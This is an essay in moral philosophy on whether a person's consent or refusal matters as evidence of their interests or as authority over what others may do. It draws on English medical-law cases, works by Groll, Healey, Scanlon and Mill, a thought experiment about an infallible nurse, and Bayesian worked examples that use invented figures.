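# Consent as evidence of another being's interests, and when its absence counts against acting

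## What consent is and what interests are

Consent is permission a person gives someone else to do something that would otherwise wrong the person giving it, such as taking their blood, borrowing their car or removing a tumour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, it gained its present standing in medicine during the twentieth century, when the doctrine of informed consent replaced an older trust that the doctor knows best. A being's interests, used here to mean the same as its welfare, are what makes its life go better or worse for it. People mostly consent to what is good for them and refuse what is bad for them, but not always, and many beings that have interests cannot consent to anything.

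Consent can be missing in different ways. In September 1993 doctors found gangrene in the right foot of a 68-year-old man, whom the English courts called C. He had chronic paranoid schizophrenia and had spent 30 years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. A surgeon advised amputation below the knee. Doctors put his chance of surviving without it at 15 per cent, and C said he would rather die with two feet than live with one, The Independent reported. But he agreed to treatment short of amputation, and his condition improved, according to 4PB's case summary, *Re C (Refusal of Medical Treatment)*.

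Suppose an ambulance brings in an unconscious woman who will die without surgery in the next hour. Nobody knows her name or can reach her family. Suppose also that a vet tries to lance an abscess on a dog's paw while the dog growls and pulls away.

C refused. A refusal here means a competent person's decision not to permit an act. The woman is silent because she has not made a decision about this operation, and her silence does not indicate what she would have decided. She could have answered yesterday and may be able to answer next week. The dog has never been able to consent to surgery or refuse it, because it cannot understand what the vet proposes. It shows dissent, which is unwillingness expressed in words or behaviour by a being that may be unable to give or withhold valid consent. Assent is willingness expressed by such a being, as when a four-year-old holds out her arm for a plaster.

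### When consent is valid

According to Hurtig's *Consent and Normativity*, philosophers broadly agree that consent gives permission only when it meets three conditions. The person must be competent, meaning she is mature enough to decide and isn't too drunk, too distressed or in too much pain to do so at the time. She must know enough about the act, including its purpose, risks and likely benefits. And she must agree voluntarily, without coercion or manipulation. *Informed Consent* gives a list of five elements that some writers in bioethics use: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. The longer list mostly splits the knowledge condition into what the doctor tells the patient and what the patient understands.

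Valid consent cannot require knowing everything about an act, because nobody does. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues for a very low bar on how much a person must understand. On this account, she has to understand only that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what the other person is asking her to permit. Suppose a doctor asks a patient, "May I draw your blood?", and he says yes, thinking that she wants to sketch it. He has not permitted a needle. A man who agrees to sex for the first time does permit it, because he understands how he and his partner will touch, even though he cannot know what it will feel like. If the bar is that low, valid consent may reveal little about whether the act will be good for the person. The man's consent, for example, is weak evidence of how he will find the experience.

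As for voluntariness, most philosophers think that coercing someone means, roughly, threatening her with a serious loss if she refuses, compared with either her present position or the one she ought to be in. Lacking good alternatives is not itself coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the case of a rich and very sick patient who will die unless she takes a thoroughly unpleasant drug. Surely she can still consent to take it. Philosophers disagree more about a poor patient who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial.

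English judges apply similar conditions to a refusal. A pregnant woman who needed a blood transfusion after a car accident turned it down, and the court found that her mother had pressured her to refuse. The judges held, as quoted by University Hospital Southampton, that a refusal is effective only if misinformation has not reduced the patient's capacity to decide and nobody else's influence has overridden her will. In everyday moral judgement, though, a "No" to an intervention in one's body often seems to count even when the speaker lacks the capacity or information to give a valid "Yes".

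Competence (lawyers usually say capacity) applies to a particular decision, not to a person as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes it as the ability to perform a task, that of making "that particular decision". The UK's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* follows the same idea. A person lacks capacity "in relation to a matter" if, at the time in question, an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to do at least one of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Others must presume that a person has capacity until someone establishes the contrary.

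It makes sense to assess capacity separately for each decision, because decisions differ in difficulty and in stakes. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* gives the example of an older adult who may be able to decide whether to give a single interview about a day centre but not whether to join a randomised drug trial. In the transfusion case, *Re T (An Adult) (Consent to Medical Treatment)*, Lord Donaldson told doctors to consider whether the patient's capacity at the time was commensurate with the gravity of her decision.

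Some direct evidence also comes from *Cross-sectional study on the dissociation of decision-making capacity* (Raffard, Bayard and colleagues, 2023), which assessed the capacity of 27 patients with schizophrenia to decide whether to take antipsychotic drugs and whether to have a COVID-19 vaccination. A third of those who could not competently consent to the drugs could competently consent to the vaccine, and the researchers found no significant association between the two capacities. With so few patients, the exact share is unreliable, and the study could easily have missed a modest association. Still, judging these patients incompetent across the board would have denied some of them a decision they were able to make. In C's case, Mr Justice Thorpe accepted that chronic mental illness had impaired C's general capacity, but found that he understood the treatment he was refusing and barred the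 hospital from amputating without his written consent, according to The Independent's *Law Report* (1993).

Hurtig comes close to arguing that competence requires reaching the right answer. He imagines a man who agrees to a large facial tattoo even though he knows that it will be expensive, painful, ugly and permanent, that it will upset his family and that he will soon stop enjoying it. Hurtig argues that the man either fails to see that the reasons against the tattoo are decisive, and so lacks relevant knowledge, or sees this and goes ahead anyway, and so is irrational and not competent. The argument applies to other choices too, and Hurtig accepts the result that people can validly consent to very few things, perhaps to nothing. Parliament took the opposite view, that an unwise decision is not enough to show that someone is unable to decide. This is much closer to ordinary practice, and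 it allows people to give valid consent to things that are bad for them.

### Wanting, assenting, submitting and approving afterwards

Wanting something is neither necessary nor sufficient for consenting to it. A patient may dread an operation yet consent to it. A Jehovah's Witness may badly want to live and know that a blood transfusion would save her, but refuse it because of her faith.

Philosophers dispute whether consent is a state of mind, separate from desire, or an act of communication. Hurtig defends the mental view with an example in which you write to ask whether you may stay at my house, I post a warm reply on Monday, and you read it on Wednesday. It seems plain that I consented on Monday, two days before you found out. He adds the case of a paralysed patient with a clear mind who agrees to surgery but has no way to say so. Under Parliament's test, she cannot make the decision,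 because she cannot communicate it by any means. The dispute makes little practical difference to someone who has to act, because a surgeon can respond only to signs of consent, and this patient gives none.

Assent requires less understanding than consent. The child with the plaster can assent without knowing what an infection is. By holding out her arm, she shows that she is willing to go along with what is happening. The dog's struggling shows that it is unwilling, though it may object to the restraint or the strange room rather than the treatment. Neither reaction is a decision about the procedure. Even so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on capacity, those who decide for infants, unconscious people or people with advanced dementia should take their perspectives into account as far as possible. How much weight assent and dissent deserve is a separate question.

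Submitting is different from choosing or permitting. A man who hands his wallet to an armed robber has chosen to do so only in a limited sense, and he hasn't given the robber permission to take it. Similarly, a dog that goes limp on a vet's table after struggling for ten minutes may have given up, and the vet could be badly mistaken to take its stillness as willingness.

Approval given after an act comes too late to permit it. If the unconscious woman wakes and thanks the surgeons, her thanks are some evidence that they served her well. But when they began operating, they could only guess that she would be grateful.

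### Three theories of what is good for someone

To ask what consent is evidence of, we need some idea of what welfare is. Welfare is what is good *for* someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a good thing but is not good for the painting. Health is only part of what is good for a person, so a surgeon who knows what is best for a foot may not know what is best for the patient. Philosophers usually sort theories of welfare into three families.

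Hedonists hold that welfare consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the classic source, measured experiences by how long they last and how intense they are. On this theory, a person who consents makes or implies a forecast of how her life will feel. She has advantages as a forecaster because she knows what she has enjoyed and dreaded before and cares about the result more than her doctor does. But she can also be wrong. A hedonist would treat C's preference for death as a prediction about life with one foot, which he had never experienced.

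Many people reject hedonism because of a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In it, a machine could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, and you would never know they were unreal. If you would decline to plug in, you seem to care about more than how things feel, such as whether you actually wrote a novel or only had the illusion of writing it.

Desire theorists take that reaction at face value. They hold that welfare consists in getting what one wants, and on the standard versions the wanted thing only has to happen, whether or not the person feels satisfied. Consent has a much closer link to welfare on this view. When C said that he wanted to keep both feet, he was reporting part of what his welfare consisted in, and losing one would have been a setback for him even if he had later adjusted to it.

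But it was only a part, and each refinement of the theory makes that part smaller. If only present desires counted, an adolescent who is furious with his mother, holds a gun to his head and wants to pull the trigger would be better off pulling it, which is absurd. So most desire theorists consider desires over a whole life, including desires the person does not have yet. If amputation would have given C ten more years, whatever he came to want in those years counts too, and he could not report it in 1993. Others count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. An orphan raised in a monastery may sincerely choose to stay a monk rather than become a cook or a gardener outside, but he has no idea what those lives are like and might choose differently if he knew.

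An objective list theorist holds that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people in their own right, not merely because they please or satisfy a desire. Some theorists say these things belong on the list because they perfect human nature, while others say nothing further unites them. On this theory, consent is a judgement about whether an act will bring such goods, and a person can get that wrong. Critics find the theory élitist because it implies that something can be good for people who neither enjoy it nor want it. Some philosophers reply with a hybrid view, on which the listed goods benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them. Her own attitude then regains much of its weight as evidence of her interests.

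A list of goods may also include autonomy, which is living one's own life by one's own decisions. Deciding for oneself is then one of the goods as well as evidence of the others. Operating on C against his will would have deprived him of some of that good, and the surgeons would have had to weigh this loss against the years gained. But this does not show that his choice was good for him overall. None of the three theories implies that informed consent or autonomous choice always makes a patient's life better.

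Most philosophers of welfare think that a single account fits every being whose life can go well or badly, including dogs. Others prefer separate accounts for children or for animals. Hedonism is the easiest account to extend to dogs. Informed-desire theories are harder to apply because they require us to say what a dog would want if it fully understood, for example, what an abscess is.

### Paternalism

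Paternalism is putting one's own judgement about what is good for someone in place of theirs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* analyses it more fully as interfering with another person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because one believes that this will promote their welfare, values or good. If the surgeons had amputated to save C's life, they would have met all three conditions.

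The woman's case is less clear. Surgeons who operate on her act without her consent, but she has not refused, and it is doubtful that they interfere with her autonomy when she has made no choice for them to override. The vet does override the dog's resistance, but that resistance is not a considered judgement about the dog's own good.

Writers on paternalism distinguish soft from hard forms. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and there is no way to warn him. A soft paternalist would stop him just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go on if he does. The soft paternalist is in effect checking whether his choice is informed and voluntary. A hard paternalist would sometimes prevent him from crossing even if he knows about the damage.

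Paternalists differ over whether to interfere only when people are mistaken about means, or also when they are mistaken about ends. A weak paternalist will restrain someone who jumps from a window believing he will float down, but not someone who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. A strong paternalist may restrain both. How often people are wrong about their ends depends partly on what welfare is. An objective list theorist can find many such mistakes, while someone who measures welfare by present desires will find hardly any.

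No theory of welfare settles whether anyone may interfere. Someone could hold a highly élitist view of the good life and still think nobody should ever force it on an adult; on some readings, Mill came close to this. English law separates the two matters similarly. In the Court of Protection's *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), the judge stated the rule that every adult capable of deciding has an absolute right to accept or refuse treatment, regardless of the decision's wisdom or consequences, and need not justify it to anyone. Under that rule, a doctor may be right that a refusal is bad for the patient and still have no right to operate. With the dog, nobody thinks the animal's own choice is final, and most of the difficulty lies in knowing what would be good for it. Whoever has to act therefore has to work out both what is good for this being and who is entitled to decide.

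## Does consent give permission or only evidence?

The judge who barred surgeons from amputating C's foot did not have to decide whether keeping it was good for him. Philosophers explain this kind of deference in two ways. On the authority view, a competent person's consent or refusal settles what others may do to them, whatever it shows about their welfare. On the evidence view, consent matters because it indicates or promotes the person's interests, and only to the extent that it does. On both views, a surgeon should usually ask first and then do as the patient says. The views differ when the surgeon has good reason to think the patient is mistaken, or when the surgeon already knows what would be good for the patient.

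### Bob and his doctor

The philosopher Daniel Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, explains the authority view through Bob, a stroke patient who needs surgery to place a feeding tube. Without it, he will not get enough nutrition to survive. Bob understands that the risks are minimal and the benefits substantial, but he doesn't think the surgery is worth the risk, and he refuses. His doctor may try to change his mind, but if she fails, she ought not to operate, even if she is sure he would be better off with the tube.

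Groll assumes that everyone agrees about this much. To show how Bob's refusal should enter the doctor's reasoning, he compares Bob with Carl. Carl needs the same tube and insists just as firmly that he does not want surgery. But he is confused about where he is, does not grasp the risks and benefits, and holds conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. Nobody has ever considered him competent to decide, so a surrogate has to decide for him. She may conclude that forcing surgery on him would cause so much distress that he is better off without it. She may also think it is good for Carl to shape his own life as far as he can. If these considerations outweigh everything in favour of the tube, Carl gets what he wants because he wants it. Groll calls Carl's will *substantially decisive* here because the surrogate weighs it with everything else that bears on his good, and it is weighty enough to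 settle the matter.

Bob's will should be *structurally decisive*, meaning that his refusal removes the question of whether the tube would be good for him from the doctor's decision. His refusal works like an instruction from someone entitled to give it. When the owner of a house tells a painter to leave the front door green, the painter follows the instruction rather than weighing it as one reason among others for keeping the door green.

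Suppose Bob's doctor treats him as the surrogate treats Carl. She weighs his wish against the benefits of the tube, finds that his wish outweighs them, and tells him she has decided he should not have surgery because he does not want it. Bob gets his way because he asked, but Groll thinks he could still protest, "It was not your decision to make!" The doctor has done what Bob wants and still failed to respect him. The fault lies in her reasoning as well as her wording, since the same reasoning would have led her to operate if the tube had offered a little more benefit or if Bob had minded surgery a little less.

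Groll also compares giving orders with giving information. If I know that a claim is false, your assurance that it is true gives me no reason to believe it. But your demand may give me a reason to comply even if I know that complying will do you no good. If consent were only evidence, it would work like the assurance, and it would stop counting once the other person knew that the act was not in the consenting person's interests.

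Bob's refusal is also evidence. The doctor can learn from it how much Bob minds the surgery, and Groll finds it plausible that deciding for himself is part of what is good for Bob. Groll also leaves open whether the practice of letting competent patients give such orders is justified by the good it does. But he argues that the doctor treating Bob should not be asking whether complying is good for Bob.

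It is harder to say exactly what Bob has authority over. In later work, Groll proposed that a competent adult has a right to be the only one who acts solely or mainly for his own good. In Groll's example, Rob hides his car keys so that his friend Fatima cannot drive to a loud concert that may damage her hearing. On Groll's later view, Rob wrongs her if he does this mainly to protect her hearing, but not if he does it to save petrol. In *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights* (2022), Stephanie Sheintul objects that people who give birthday presents also act mainly for someone else's good. A woman who buys a book for a co-worker who likes reading does not owe him an apology. She does wrong him if he has asked not to be given a book and she gives him one anyway, hoping to improve him. Sheintul concludes that if paternalism towards competent adults infringes any right, it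 is a right against others taking over decisions that are legitimately one's own, though she does not commit herself to saying that people have this right. Her account fits Bob's protest well, because he complains that the doctor took over his decision, not that she cared about his health.

### The case for treating consent as evidence

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives the classic argument for letting people look after their own good. Mill thought that each person cares more about his own well-being than almost anyone else does, and that even an ordinary person knows his own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders can. Outsiders who interfere to help him will therefore often misjudge what is good for him.

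The man at the damaged bridge illustrates this. Mill lets others stop him when they cannot warn him and the bridge is certain to give way. But according to *On Liberty*, if crossing is merely dangerous, only the man can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should then warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think properly. A passer-by can see the rotten planks but may not know that the man's daughter is ill on the far side. Similarly, Bob knows better than his doctor how he feels about having a feeding tube, even though the doctor knows much more about feeding tubes.

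The strength of this argument depends on how well people judge their own good, which the next section discusses. But Mill also wrote, in a line that Sheintul quotes, that a person's independence in what merely concerns himself is "of right, absolute". Self-knowledge alone does not seem to support so strong a claim, because if consent is a good but imperfect guide to someone's interests, overriding it seems justified when it is clearly wrong.

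A utilitarian, who judges acts or rules by how much they promote welfare, can reply that trying to pick out those cases may produce worse results than following a firm rule. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 competent patients refuse an operation, and that refusing is the better choice for 90 of them and the worse choice for 10. Their doctor judges correctly in 80 per cent of cases of either kind. If she overrides every refusal she thinks is mistaken, she will rightly override 8 patients, but she will make 20 errors by wrongly overriding 18 and leaving 2 mistaken refusals alone. If she respects every refusal, she will make only 10 errors. She should therefore follow the rule, because her patients are right more often than she is.

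This depends on the stakes as well as the numbers. If each mistaken refusal did three times as much harm as each wrongful operation, the rule would cause 30 units of harm and the doctor's judgement only 24. But the calculation leaves out some advantages of the rule. People who make their own decisions may learn from their mistakes and choose better later. They can also go to hospital without worrying that someone will overrule them.

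In his doctoral thesis *The Power of Consent*, Richard Healey (2016) argues that neither version of the evidence view explains why people have to ask. Against the simple version, he imagines that you are ill and I describe your symptoms to a doctor over the phone. The doctor correctly concludes that you need an injection, which I have to hand. You have no idea what is wrong with you, so the doctor's opinion is much better evidence about your interests than anything you could say. Clearly, I should still ask before I inject you. If consent were only information about what is good for you, it is not obvious why I would need it.

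A defender of the evidence view can reasonably reply that, in any realistic version of the case, there is something left to find out. By asking, I might learn that you are allergic to the drug, are terrified of needles, or have a religious objection that neither the doctor nor I knew about.

Healey has two objections to the version with a firm rule. First, nobody knows whether our current rules are the ones that would do most for people's welfare. Perhaps people would be better off overall if doctors did not need consent, or if nobody could validly consent to cage fighting. But people who believe that doctors must ask don't think they need to wait for a study before believing it. Second, this version does not explain why it would be wrong to break the rule when someone knows that breaking it would serve the patient better. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart called sticking to a rule in such cases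 "rule worship". A utilitarian who agrees with Smart can treat the requirement of consent as a rule of thumb, to use when we can't do better. Healey accepts that this position is coherent but thinks it conflicts with too many firm moral judgements.

I find the second objection stronger than the first because it concerns a case where overriding someone would go well. The first relies on people's confidence that doctors must ask. That confidence shows that they don't regard consent as a way to promote welfare, but they could be wrong about that. They learned their moral rules in a world where overriding people often goes badly, which may be why the rules feel absolute.

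### What else choosing is worth

On the evidence view as described so far, consent is mainly a source of information. But people also want to make their own choices for other reasons. T. M. Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, distinguishes three kinds of value a choice can have for the person making it.

At a restaurant, Scanlon usually wants his meal to depend on what he orders, because he is then more likely to enjoy it. He calls this the *predictive* value of choice. His order predicts his enjoyment well only if he knows the cuisine and is not drunk or trying to impress his companions. The predictive value of choosing also depends on the alternatives, since at an exotic restaurant he may get a better meal if his more sophisticated friends order for him.

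On his wedding anniversary, Scanlon wants to choose his wife's present himself. If he only wanted her to like it, it would be better to let her choose. But a present he chooses reflects his feelings about her, his memory of what she likes, and the time he was willing to spend finding it. This is the *demonstrative* value of choice. He says he feels the same way, only more strongly, about choosing his career and how to live.

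Choice can also have *symbolic* value. Where people are expected to decide for themselves unless they are incompetent, taking a decision away from someone suggests that she is incompetent. Scanlon might therefore prefer to order his own dinner, even though his friends would choose better, to avoid revealing his ignorance of food and wine in public.

Only a choice's predictive value is a matter of evidence, and it shrinks as other ways of predicting what the person would want improve. If Scanlon's friends always knew exactly what he would enjoy, his own order would have no predictive value. But the anniversary present would still be his own choice even if a shop assistant could reliably pick a better one. Likewise, even if Bob's doctor could predict perfectly how Bob would feel after surgery, Bob's refusal would still express how he weighs survival against risk, and overriding it would still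 mark Bob as someone who cannot be trusted with the decision.

An evidence theorist can accept all this. She gives weight to consent both when it indicates a person's interests and when it promotes them, and a person may have an interest in choosing his own presents or in not being humiliated. But she then has to weigh these goods against others. Choice can even have negative value. Scanlon, for example, would rather not be the one to decide whether a job goes to his friend or a stranger. He also considers the loss of freedom from seat-belt laws trivial, though he knows others disagree.

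Scanlon thinks the demand to let outcomes depend on people's choices is independent of the demand to promote their welfare, and that the two often conflict. This is partly because people making moral arguments about rules and institutions rarely use the exact value a choice has for one individual. They use a rough standard, on which it is very important for everyone to choose what they wear and whom they live with, and much less important to choose these things for others. This supports a firm rule of asking in a different way from the calculation about the 100 patients, because the rule would rest on how much people can reasonably care about making such choices, and not only on how often they choose well.

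### Control as an interest

Healey defends a position between the two views. He agrees with evidence theorists that the power of consent rests on people's interests. He agrees with authority theorists that, once a person has this power, her consent or refusal counts even when it does not serve her interests.

He is mainly concerned with people's interest in controlling their own bodies, minds and surroundings. People need a good deal of this control to shape their own lives and to have relationships. Someone who could not control what others knew about her, for example, could hardly have both close friends and ordinary colleagues. He also draws on an argument that torture and rape damage a person's sense of self largely by taking away her control over how she presents herself to others.

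According to Healey, this control has two parts. Rights keep others out of your body and your house unless you say otherwise. Consent lets you make exceptions, so that a surgeon can operate, a plumber can fix the sink and a lover can touch you. If you could only keep people out, you would be safe but very isolated. You have to give consent intentionally, so a passing wish does not count as consent.

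Suppose Alison is having a party and hasn't invited Bert. He asks whether he can come. She feels awkward and says yes, though she would much prefer him to stay at home. If Bert knows this, her yes is poor evidence that his presence would be good for her. But if she sincerely gave him permission, he does not violate her right by coming. Healey can explain this without claiming that her yes made the party better for her. Her interest in controlling who enters her home helps to justify her right to decide, and she used that right when she said yes.

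Massimo Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, also argues that people have the power to consent because having it is valuable to them. Without it, a surgeon who operated on you, or a neighbour who came in to water your plants, would wrong you. He accepts David Owens's point that we sometimes have an interest in giving permission even when we have no interest in the permitted act. Telling a friend that she may use your car can strengthen your friendship even if she never drives it. Renzo adds that consent protects the person who receives it. The neighbour does not want to do wrong, so he wants to know whether he may enter your flat. With your consent, he knows that he may, whether or not you are right that the plants need watering.

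All this suggests that people concerned only with interests would want to have the power of consent. But it raises a question that Healey puts to utilitarians: if the right to decide exists because of Alison's or Bob's interests, why respect it when ignoring it would serve those interests better?

Healey's answer is that we care about how other people treat our interests as well as about how our lives go. When a doctor operates on us without asking, we object first to her failure to recognise that the decision was ours, not to the possibility that she left us worse off. A right can provide this recognition only if it excludes some reasons from the start, including how much good an intrusion would do. If the doctor respects the right only when she calculates that doing so is best, she treats the patient's control as something for her to grant or withhold.

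### A predictor who is never wrong

In real cases, it is hard to tell whether we object to someone acting without consent because they might be mistaken about the other person's interests or because the decision was not theirs to make. To separate the two, suppose that a nurse always knows what will make her patients' lives go better. One patient, Nadia, is a competent adult who is awake and reading in bed. The nurse knows that a certain drug would benefit Nadia and adds it to her drip without asking. Nadia has never thought about the drug. It works painlessly, and she never finds out about it.

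None of the evidential reasons for asking apply here. Mill thought outsiders lack knowledge of a person's circumstances and care less about her than she does. But this nurse knows everything relevant, and we can suppose she cares as much about Nadia's good as Nadia does. The firm rule was better than the doctor's judgement because the doctor made mistakes, which this nurse doesn't. In Scanlon's terms, Nadia's choice no longer has predictive value.

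Evidence theorists need not approve of what the nurse did, because the nurse has to count everything that is good for Nadia. If it is good for Nadia to run her own life, or to be treated as someone who can, then acting without asking deprives her of some of that good, and asking takes only ten seconds. Someone who could perfectly predict what benefits people would find that asking usually benefits them, so she would ask far more often than a nurse who looked only at health.

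The views disagree only if asking would do more harm than good. Suppose Nadia is competent but anxious about medicines, and the question would ruin her week. The nurse has considered the worry, the value to Nadia of deciding for herself, and every other way in which asking would be good or bad for her, and has correctly concluded that not being asked is better for her. On the evidence view, Nadia may have lost something, such as a chance to exercise control, but she has gained more, so nobody has a complaint on her behalf.

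Authority theorists would say that the nurse has wronged Nadia, even though Nadia never refused. Groll points out that Bob's doctor would still be acting paternalistically if she operated before Bob found out that he needed a tube. He would have made no decision for her to override, but only because she had not let him make one. Sheintul could say that the nurse took over a decision about Nadia's body that belonged to Nadia.

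Even if Nadia had privately decided to accept the drug, her decision might not justify what the nurse did. In another of Groll's examples, Ernest badly wants his friend Sabina to pay off his debts but has not got round to asking. She pays them without considering what he wants. Groll thinks her attitude is still paternalistic, because she does what he wants only by luck. Renzo's theory gives a similar result. He holds that a person can waive a right just by deciding to, but that her consent is defective if the other person acts without being sensitive to it. The other person may then owe her an apology or an explanation. The nurse acts for Nadia's good without regard to her will, and would have done the same whatever Nadia had decided.

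The views also disagree about what the nurse should do next. Philosophers often think that someone who infringes a right, even permissibly, still owes the other person something. On the authority view, the nurse owes Nadia an explanation and perhaps an apology, even if the drug cured her. On the evidence view, the nurse should explain herself only if this would do some good, and it would probably just make Nadia anxious.

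But someone who thinks the nurse wronged Nadia can still hold that the nurse was right to act, all things considered. In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Michael Cholbi (2016) argues that paternalism is objectionable because the paternalist puts her own judgement in place of someone else's, and that this objection is powerful but not always decisive. How large a benefit it takes to outweigh the objection depends on how the paternalist interferes. You might encourage a friend to be frugal by insisting that she not buy you birthday presents, or by disabling the pop-up advertisements on her computer that lead her to overspend. Cholbi thinks the second is worse, because it reaches further into how she makes decisions. On this view, the nurse might be justified in giving Nadia the drug secretly if it saved her life, but probably not if it cured a mild rash. Strict authority theorists would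 not allow either, since they hold that Nadia's decision settles the matter and that the nurse therefore had to let her make it.

Evidence theorists can reply that the case is a poor guide to what matters. Nobody has ever met such a nurse, but we have all met people who wrongly thought they knew what was best for us, and when we imagine the nurse, we may really be reacting to them. A hospital that let its staff act without asking whenever they felt certain would be dreadful, because people feel certain much more often than they are right. So an evidence theorist can want every real nurse to be trained never to do this, and can even want the hospital to discipline the nurse in our story, while holding that Nadia came to no harm.

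Evidence theorists can also ask why a competent person's decision should have authority when it does her no good. Groll admits that he doesn't have a full answer. He says that a paternalist is often justified in believing that someone will choose badly, yet most of us think the paternalist still shouldn't interfere. Explaining why is hard, he says, and would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy. If autonomy is valuable because it makes Nadia's life go better, the nurse has already counted that benefit among Nadia's interests.

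An authority theorist can reply that this assumes what it is supposed to prove. If every wrong must make somebody's life go worse, the nurse did nothing wrong, but some wrongs do not seem to do that. Suppose a lodger reads your diary while you are out, tells nobody, thinks no worse of you and puts it back where it was. Most people would say he wronged you, though it is hard to say how your life went worse. Our reactions may come from experience with fallible people, but the evidence theorist has not shown that this is their only source. Many people still object to what the nurse did even after fully accepting that she could not be mistaken.

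Groll raises one problem for the authority view. Eleanor, who owns a company, bans trans fats from the staff cafeteria for her employees' good, although they all oppose the ban. Zella introduces the same ban at another company after her employees ask for it, but she does so because she is convinced that it would be good for them, and she does not think she needs their permission. Groll thinks that only Eleanor acts wrongly. But both groups are competent, and neither owner treats their wishes as having the authority to settle the matter. If disregarding that authority is what makes Eleanor's ban wrong, Zella's seems wrong too. Groll therefore prefers to say that paternalism is wrong when it rests partly on a belief that competent people are likely to judge badly, a belief that Eleanor holds about her employees and Zella does not.

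Nadia's case does not fit this second account very well. The account gives grounds to condemn the nurse if she stays silent because she expects Nadia to choose foolishly, but not if she is sure Nadia would choose wisely and only wants to spare her the worry. Yet the decision seems to have been just as much Nadia's either way. Groll isn't sure whether the second account should replace the appeal to authority or be added to it, and he concedes that it is less intuitive where someone clearly has a right to decide. A patient's medication is surely such a case, which is a reason to keep both the account and the appeal to authority.

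Healey would say that Nadia has lost a relationship with the nurse in which each recognises the other's control over her own life. It does not matter much that she never finds out, because she wrongly believes that nobody will put drugs into her body without asking. Someone who would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine may well care about the difference between having control and seeming to have it.

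But if this relationship is part of Nadia's good, the nurse has weighed it and found that the benefits of silence are greater. If it gives the nurse a reason to ask even when asking makes Nadia's life go worse, Healey is most of the way to the authority view. He would probably accept that view's account of what the nurse should do, and insist only that interests explain why. Having a right means that others may not decide each case by weighing the holder's interests, even if they would weigh them correctly. An evidence theorist will find this unsatisfying, because she thinks the only point of the right was to make people's lives go better.

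I don't think the predictor settles the dispute, but it narrows it. The two sides can agree about the drug, Nadia's anxiety, and even how much making her own decisions is worth to her. They disagree about whether her control over her own body matters only as part of what makes her life go well. But an actual nurse might be mistaken about what is good for Nadia, so even if she thinks consent is only evidence, she has a reason to ask, and then needs to know how far to trust the answer.

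## How much a given consent shows

A patient's consent to an operation is good evidence that the operation is in the patient's interests if people usually agree to operations that are good for them and usually refuse ones that are bad for them. A pregnancy test is useful for a similar reason, since most pregnant women test positive and most other women test negative.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on this. The figures here are invented. Suppose a surgeon offers the same procedure to 100 patients, and that it would be good for 60 of them and bad for 40. Before a patient answers, she should think it 0.6 probable that the procedure is good for him. Suppose also that patients say yes in 90 per cent of the good cases and 30 per cent of the bad ones. Then 54 of the 60 say yes, and so do 12 of the 40. The procedure is good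 for 54 of the 66 who consent, so a yes raises the probability to about 0.82:

P(good | yes) = (0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.54 / 0.66 ≈ 0.82

The other 34 patients say no. The procedure would have been good for only 6 of them, so when a patient says no, the probability that the procedure would be good for that patient falls to about 0.18.

Now suppose the surgeon explains the procedure badly, and 80 per cent of the patients for whom it would be bad still say yes. Of 100 patients, 86 say yes, and the procedure is good for 54 of them, so a yes raises her probability that it is good for a patient only from 0.6 to about 0.63. The other 14 say no, and 6 of them would have benefited, so a no lowers that probability to about 0.43.

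The likelihood ratio measures the strength of an answer as evidence. It is the probability of the answer if the act is good for the person, divided by its probability if the act is bad for them. A well-informed yes has a ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3, and a well-informed no has a ratio of 0.1/0.7, or 1/7. The surgeon multiplies her starting odds by the ratio. Her starting odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so a well-informed yes raises them to 4.5, a probability of 0.82. A ratio of 1 would leave her odds unchanged, and the poorly informed yes has a ratio close to that, 1.125.

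The poorly informed patient's no has a ratio of 1/2, so it still changes her estimate a fair amount. If patients say yes to nearly everything, she learns little from a yes and more from a no. The table adds two more invented patients, one who feels pressed to agree and one who is terrified of surgery.

| Patient | Says yes if it is good for them | Says yes if it is bad for them | Probability it is good after a yes | Probability it is good after a no |
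|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 90% | 30% | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Poorly informed | 90% | 80% | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Pressed to agree | 98% | 80% | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Terrified of surgery | 40% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.50 |

### What makes an answer better evidence

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* describes Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer and agrees to join an early trial of an experimental vaccine after his oncologist goes through the consent form and answers his questions. A week later, when she asks whether he is worried about the risks, he is surprised to hear that there are any, because she is a doctor. On the paper's low bar for understanding, his ignorance of the risks does not invalidate his consent. But he would have agreed whether the risks were small or large, so his consent is hardly any evidence that the trial is good for him.

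The person asking for consent can also make it weaker evidence. In another version of the case, the oncologist knows of three risks and tells Miguel about only two. According to the paper, his consent is then invalid because she has controlled his decision by withholding the third. If nobody had known about that risk, his consent would have been valid, even though he would have known the same things. In both versions, his consent doesn't show whether he would accept the third risk. But a doctor who chooses what to leave out will probably leave out whatever would put patients off, so she will get consent in many cases where the treatment is against the patient's interests.

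Even an honest doctor can read too much into a patient's consent. Suppose a patient agrees to an operation only because his doctor recommends it. That may be sensible if she is a good doctor, but she already used her own opinion to reach her estimate of 0.6. If his agreement makes her more confident, she is counting that opinion twice.

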